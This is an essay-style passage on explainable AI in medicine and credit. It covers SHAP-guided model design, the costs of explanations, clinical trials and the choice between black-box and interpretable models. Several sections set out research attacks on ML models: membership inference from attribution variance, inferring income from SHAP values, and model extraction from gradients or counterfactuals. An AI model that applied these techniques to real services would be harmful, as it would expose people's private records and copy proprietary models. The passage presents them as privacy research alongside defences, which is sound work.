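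### Using SHAP to design a transparent model

A developer can also use a black box and its explanations to improve an interpretable model, then deploy only the interpretable one. *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data* (Yan, 2026) used this approach to predict falls among people aged 50 or over. The data covered 220,341 patients in the Lothian region of Scotland, of whom 8,489 had a fall or related injury within a year.

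The final model was a Cox regression, a standard medical method that multiplies a baseline risk by a factor for each of the patient's characteristics. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which characteristics to include, which need a curve instead of a straight line, and which change one another's effects. Yan trained a random survival forest, a black box made of many decision trees, and used its SHAP values to make these choices. Yan then removed 15 of the 59 candidate characteristics and added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and local deprivation. The SHAP values also suggested that the effect of age depends on frailty, stroke, osteoporosis and the use of certain diuretics.

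Yan measured accuracy with the C-index, which is roughly the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two people falls first. It rose by 0.004 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.007), from 0.715 to 0.719, or about four more correctly ordered pairs in every 1,000, which few patients would notice. When Yan started with all 409 available features, the C-index rose more, from 0.713 to 0.722, while the number of parameters fell from 423 to 129. The predicted risks also matched the observed ones better.

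This use of SHAP avoids most of the problems with premises 1 and 2. If a SHAP value is misleading, the developer may drop a useful feature or add an unnecessary curve, but a test on new patients can show whether the Cox model got worse. Nobody has to trust the explanation when treating a patient. However, the method needs a transparent model that can perform well on the task, so it is of little help with X-rays.

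### What explanations reveal about people

Explanations can leak information about the people whose records a developer used to train a model. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a clinic trained its model only on records of patients with HIV, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

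Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed how gradients can give the answer away. Training pushes the model's decision boundary away from the training cases, so a small change to one of those cases usually has little effect on the output. The attributions for that case are then all small and vary little from feature to feature. The attacker therefore guesses that a record *x* was in the training data if

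$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi(x))\le\tau$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions and *τ* is a threshold, which the attacker can set by training a similar model.

The attack worked on shopping records and on hospital records from Texas. Both models had largely memorised their training data. The Texas model was 98% accurate on its training cases and 52% accurate on new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on census data and on records of diabetes patients, where the models were about equally accurate on training cases and new ones. It also failed on photographs, and on explanations from LIME and SmoothGrad. Even where it worked, an attacker who saw the model's probabilities but no explanation did nearly as well as one with the best available information. The explanation therefore helps an attacker most when a service otherwise reveals only its decision.

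Later attacks have weakened some of these reassuring results. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies. In one, an attack succeeded on photographs with seven explanation methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad (AUC about 0.92 to 0.93). That attack also used a better procedure, and a version without explanations still beat older attacks. On a set of home-equity loans, the distance to a counterfactual let attackers identify 5.13% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of others. The same approach was close to guessing in several tests on census and diabetes data. Oksuz and colleagues want researchers to compare the same attacker with and without the explanation, because otherwise nobody can tell how much the explanation leaks.

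Explanations that show influential training examples are much more dangerous, because they reveal the records themselves. Shokri and colleagues trained simple models on 2,000 of the diabetes patients' records at a time. When each explanation showed the five most influential records, 63% of the training patients appeared in the explanation of their own prediction. Every child under ten did, though only about four of each 2,000 patients were that young. Unusual people tend to influence a model more, so a method that might help protect minorities from a biased model can also expose their records. However, Black people in the census data were slightly less exposed than average.

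An explanation can also reveal private details about the person it describes. Suppose a linear credit model adds 0.01 to the score for each £1,000 of income, and the average income is £40,000. Anyone who knows this and intercepts a SHAP value of −0.10 for income can calculate that the applicant earns £30,000, which is £10,000 below the average. For more complicated models, the attacker has to learn the relationship from many queries. Oksuz and colleagues describe researchers who did so against machine learning services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. An adverse action notice that lists reasons without numbers reveals far less.

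Developers can blur explanations or add random noise to them. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, such measures cut leakage by 46.5–95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But no defence works everywhere. Switching off the explanation service does not stop an attacker who can compute explanations from the model's predictions.

### Copying the model and gaming the score

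Gradients also make a model easier to copy. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) start with a linear model, whose gradient is its list of weights, so one explanation reveals the whole model. A network with one hidden layer requires more queries because its gradient is constant within each region of the input space and changes only at the borders, where a hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker searches along a line for two nearby points with different gradients, and the difference between those gradients gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign. With *h* hidden units, the attack needs roughly *h* log *h* queries, regardless of how many input features the model has.

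Copying a larger network requires an approximate method, which trains the copy to match the original's gradients as well as its answers. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, Milli and colleagues needed 10 queries with gradients to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 without them. For two larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients gave almost no protection against copying.

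Counterfactuals also help attackers copy a model. Wachter and colleagues recommended them partly because a lender can provide them without disclosing its model's internals. One counterfactual doesn't disclose the internals, but thousands can. Oksuz and colleagues report that attackers used 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with an income model on about 93% of cases. Attackers have recovered decision trees and linear models exactly from optimal counterfactuals. The nearest counterfactual rules out many possibilities for how the model works, which makes it especially informative both to an applicant and to someone copying the model.

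Copying mainly hurts the company that built the model. It threatens other people when the copy helps someone evade a safeguard, as when a fraudster tests applications in private before submitting one. Publishing an interpretable model reveals even more than an explanation does, so the risk of copying is a reason against explanation only when the alternative is a black box that stays secret. Rudin sees the profits from secrecy as a major obstacle to interpretable models, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that then becomes public.

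Applicants could also use an explanation to raise their score without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose a lender's model lowers applicants' scores for having a card near its limit, and that 5% of the borrowers it accepts default, while 15% of those it refuses for this reason would. If 100 refused applicants get accepted by spreading the same debt over more cards, and they join 900 of the safer borrowers, the default rate rises from 5% to 6%. The lender may respond by tightening its standards for everyone.

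Rudin replies that a score people can game was probably badly designed, and that improving a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. This is right for features such as total debt, where applicants have to do something useful to improve their score. The argument is less convincing for features that are only signs of risk, which can still improve predictions as long as few people know about them. Lenders can reduce gaming by recommending only changes that would make repayment more likely, but Rudin's argument then becomes a reason to leave the other features out of the model.

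### Computing time, reading time and false reassurance

Explaining a tabular model's decisions usually takes little computing. Shokri and colleagues found that LIME took a few seconds per case. At three seconds each, explaining a million refused applications would take one processor 35 days, or 50 processors less than a day. Averaging explanations over 25 retrained models, as Caraker and colleagues recommend when rankings are unstable, takes 25 times as much computing for both training and explaining. That is practical for a credit model, but not for a language model that takes weeks to train on thousands of chips.

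Interpretable models can also take considerable time and expertise to build. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's properties did not reliably indicate which one to use, so a developer has to try several. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can require more computing and expertise, but argues that in high-stakes uses these cost less than a flawed model does.

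The time people spend reading explanations costs more. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnoses were 126 words longer than its plain ones. A radiologist who reads 240 words a minute and sees 60 scans a day would spend about half an hour a day reading the extra text. A hospital should compare the benefit of the explanations with what the radiologist could do in that time, such as taking a second look at the most doubtful scans.

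False reassurance is potentially the most serious drawback of post-hoc explanations, because it can lead people to skip a check that would have worked. Rudin describes a photograph of a dog whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Researchers often show only the map for the correct label, which looks convincing because it highlights the dog. A hospital could guard against this by asking to see the map for a wrong diagnosis too. If the two maps look alike, neither explains why the model chose one diagnosis over the other.

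### Testing results instead of explaining them

Some critics think explanation is the wrong thing to ask for. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it helped patients. On this view, a hospital that prefers an explainable model to a more accurate one harms patients to gain an understanding that medicine often lacks anyway.

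Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argued that current methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient, because a clinician still has to guess what a highlighted area means. They recommended thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals, and advised against making explanation a condition of clinical use. They still thought explanations could help developers find faults.

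The pneumonia model is the best objection to relying on validation with stored data. A test on past patients would have confirmed that those with asthma rarely died, because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care too. Data from other hospitals would probably have shown the same pattern. The danger would have appeared only once the model began to change who received treatment, and even then an average over all patients could have masked deaths in a small group. London's comparison with drugs therefore supports a stricter requirement than a good score on old records, because drug developers have to give the treatment to some people and not others, then compare what happens to the two groups.

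A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested AI in this way on about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the scans without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, many of which screening had missed, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not measure deaths.

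The system scored each woman's risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read her scans. It also marked suspicious areas on the images. These marks resemble a saliency map, but they show where the system found a possible cancer, not why it gave its score, and a radiologist can check them by looking at the breast tissue. Because the AI group got the scores and the marks together, the trial can't show how much the marks contributed, though a hospital can decide whether to adopt the whole system without knowing this.

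Trials like this test the combined effect of the model and its users, so they can support using a black box even if nobody can explain it. But they are slow and expensive, and the results may not apply to another country's screening programme or to a newer version of the software. Hospitals would still need to monitor error rates after adopting a system, especially for groups too small to affect the trial's average.

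### When a black box is worth the risk

Suppose a screening programme sees 5,000 patients a year who have a disease, and must choose between two models. The interpretable model misses 500 of these patients. The black box has a 20% chance of relying on a shortcut, in which case it misses 1,500. Otherwise, it misses 400.

The calculation assumes that every missed case does equal harm and that the interpretable model has no hidden shortcut. It also assumes that when checks catch a shortcut in the black box, the developer can repair it fully, so that it misses 400. Checks cost nothing and never reject a sound model. If *c* is the chance that the checks catch a shortcut, the expected number of cases that the black box misses each year is

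$$400+0.20\times(1-c)\times1{,}100=620-220c$$

This is below 500 only if *c* is more than about 55%. Without any checks, the black box would miss 620 cases on average, although it is the better model four times out of five.

The threshold depends strongly on how accurate the interpretable model is. The table changes only that assumption.

| Cases missed by the interpretable model | Chance of catching a shortcut above which the black box is better |
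|---|---|
| 420 | 91% |
| 450 | 77% |
| 500 | 55% |
| 550 | 32% |
| 600 | 9% |

The gap in accuracy is often small for tabular data, so the top rows are probably more realistic there, and the checks would have to be very good to justify a black box. For medical images, an interpretable model may miss so many more cases that even weak checks are enough to justify one.

The value of explanations depends on what they add to the other checks. Suppose tests on outside data, comparisons between subgroups and edited images together catch 50% of shortcuts. The black box then misses an average of 510 cases a year, slightly more than the interpretable model's 500. If heat maps reveal a fifth of the shortcuts that the other tests miss, the total caught rises to 60% and the average falls by 22 to 488, which makes the black box the better choice. But if the hospital skips the test on outside data because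 the maps look clean, and the share of shortcuts caught falls to 30%, the average rises to 554. Given the evidence from planted signals in medical images, it is hard to count on heat maps for a large contribution.

A hospital might also reasonably refuse to decide by averages. The average of 488 missed cases comes from a 92% chance of missing 400 and an 8% chance of missing 1,500. Some hospitals would accept 12 more missed cases a year on average to avoid the risk of missing 1,500.

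To make this comparison, a buyer has to know how well an interpretable model would do. Rudin proposes requiring companies that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Rudin's stronger proposal is to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. The reporting rule seems easier to defend, since it would still allow a black box that saves more lives. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that banks justify choosing a complex model, which would serve a similar purpose. A company could still make its black box look better by reporting the accuracy of a badly built interpretable model, so a regulator would need to let outsiders try to build a better one.
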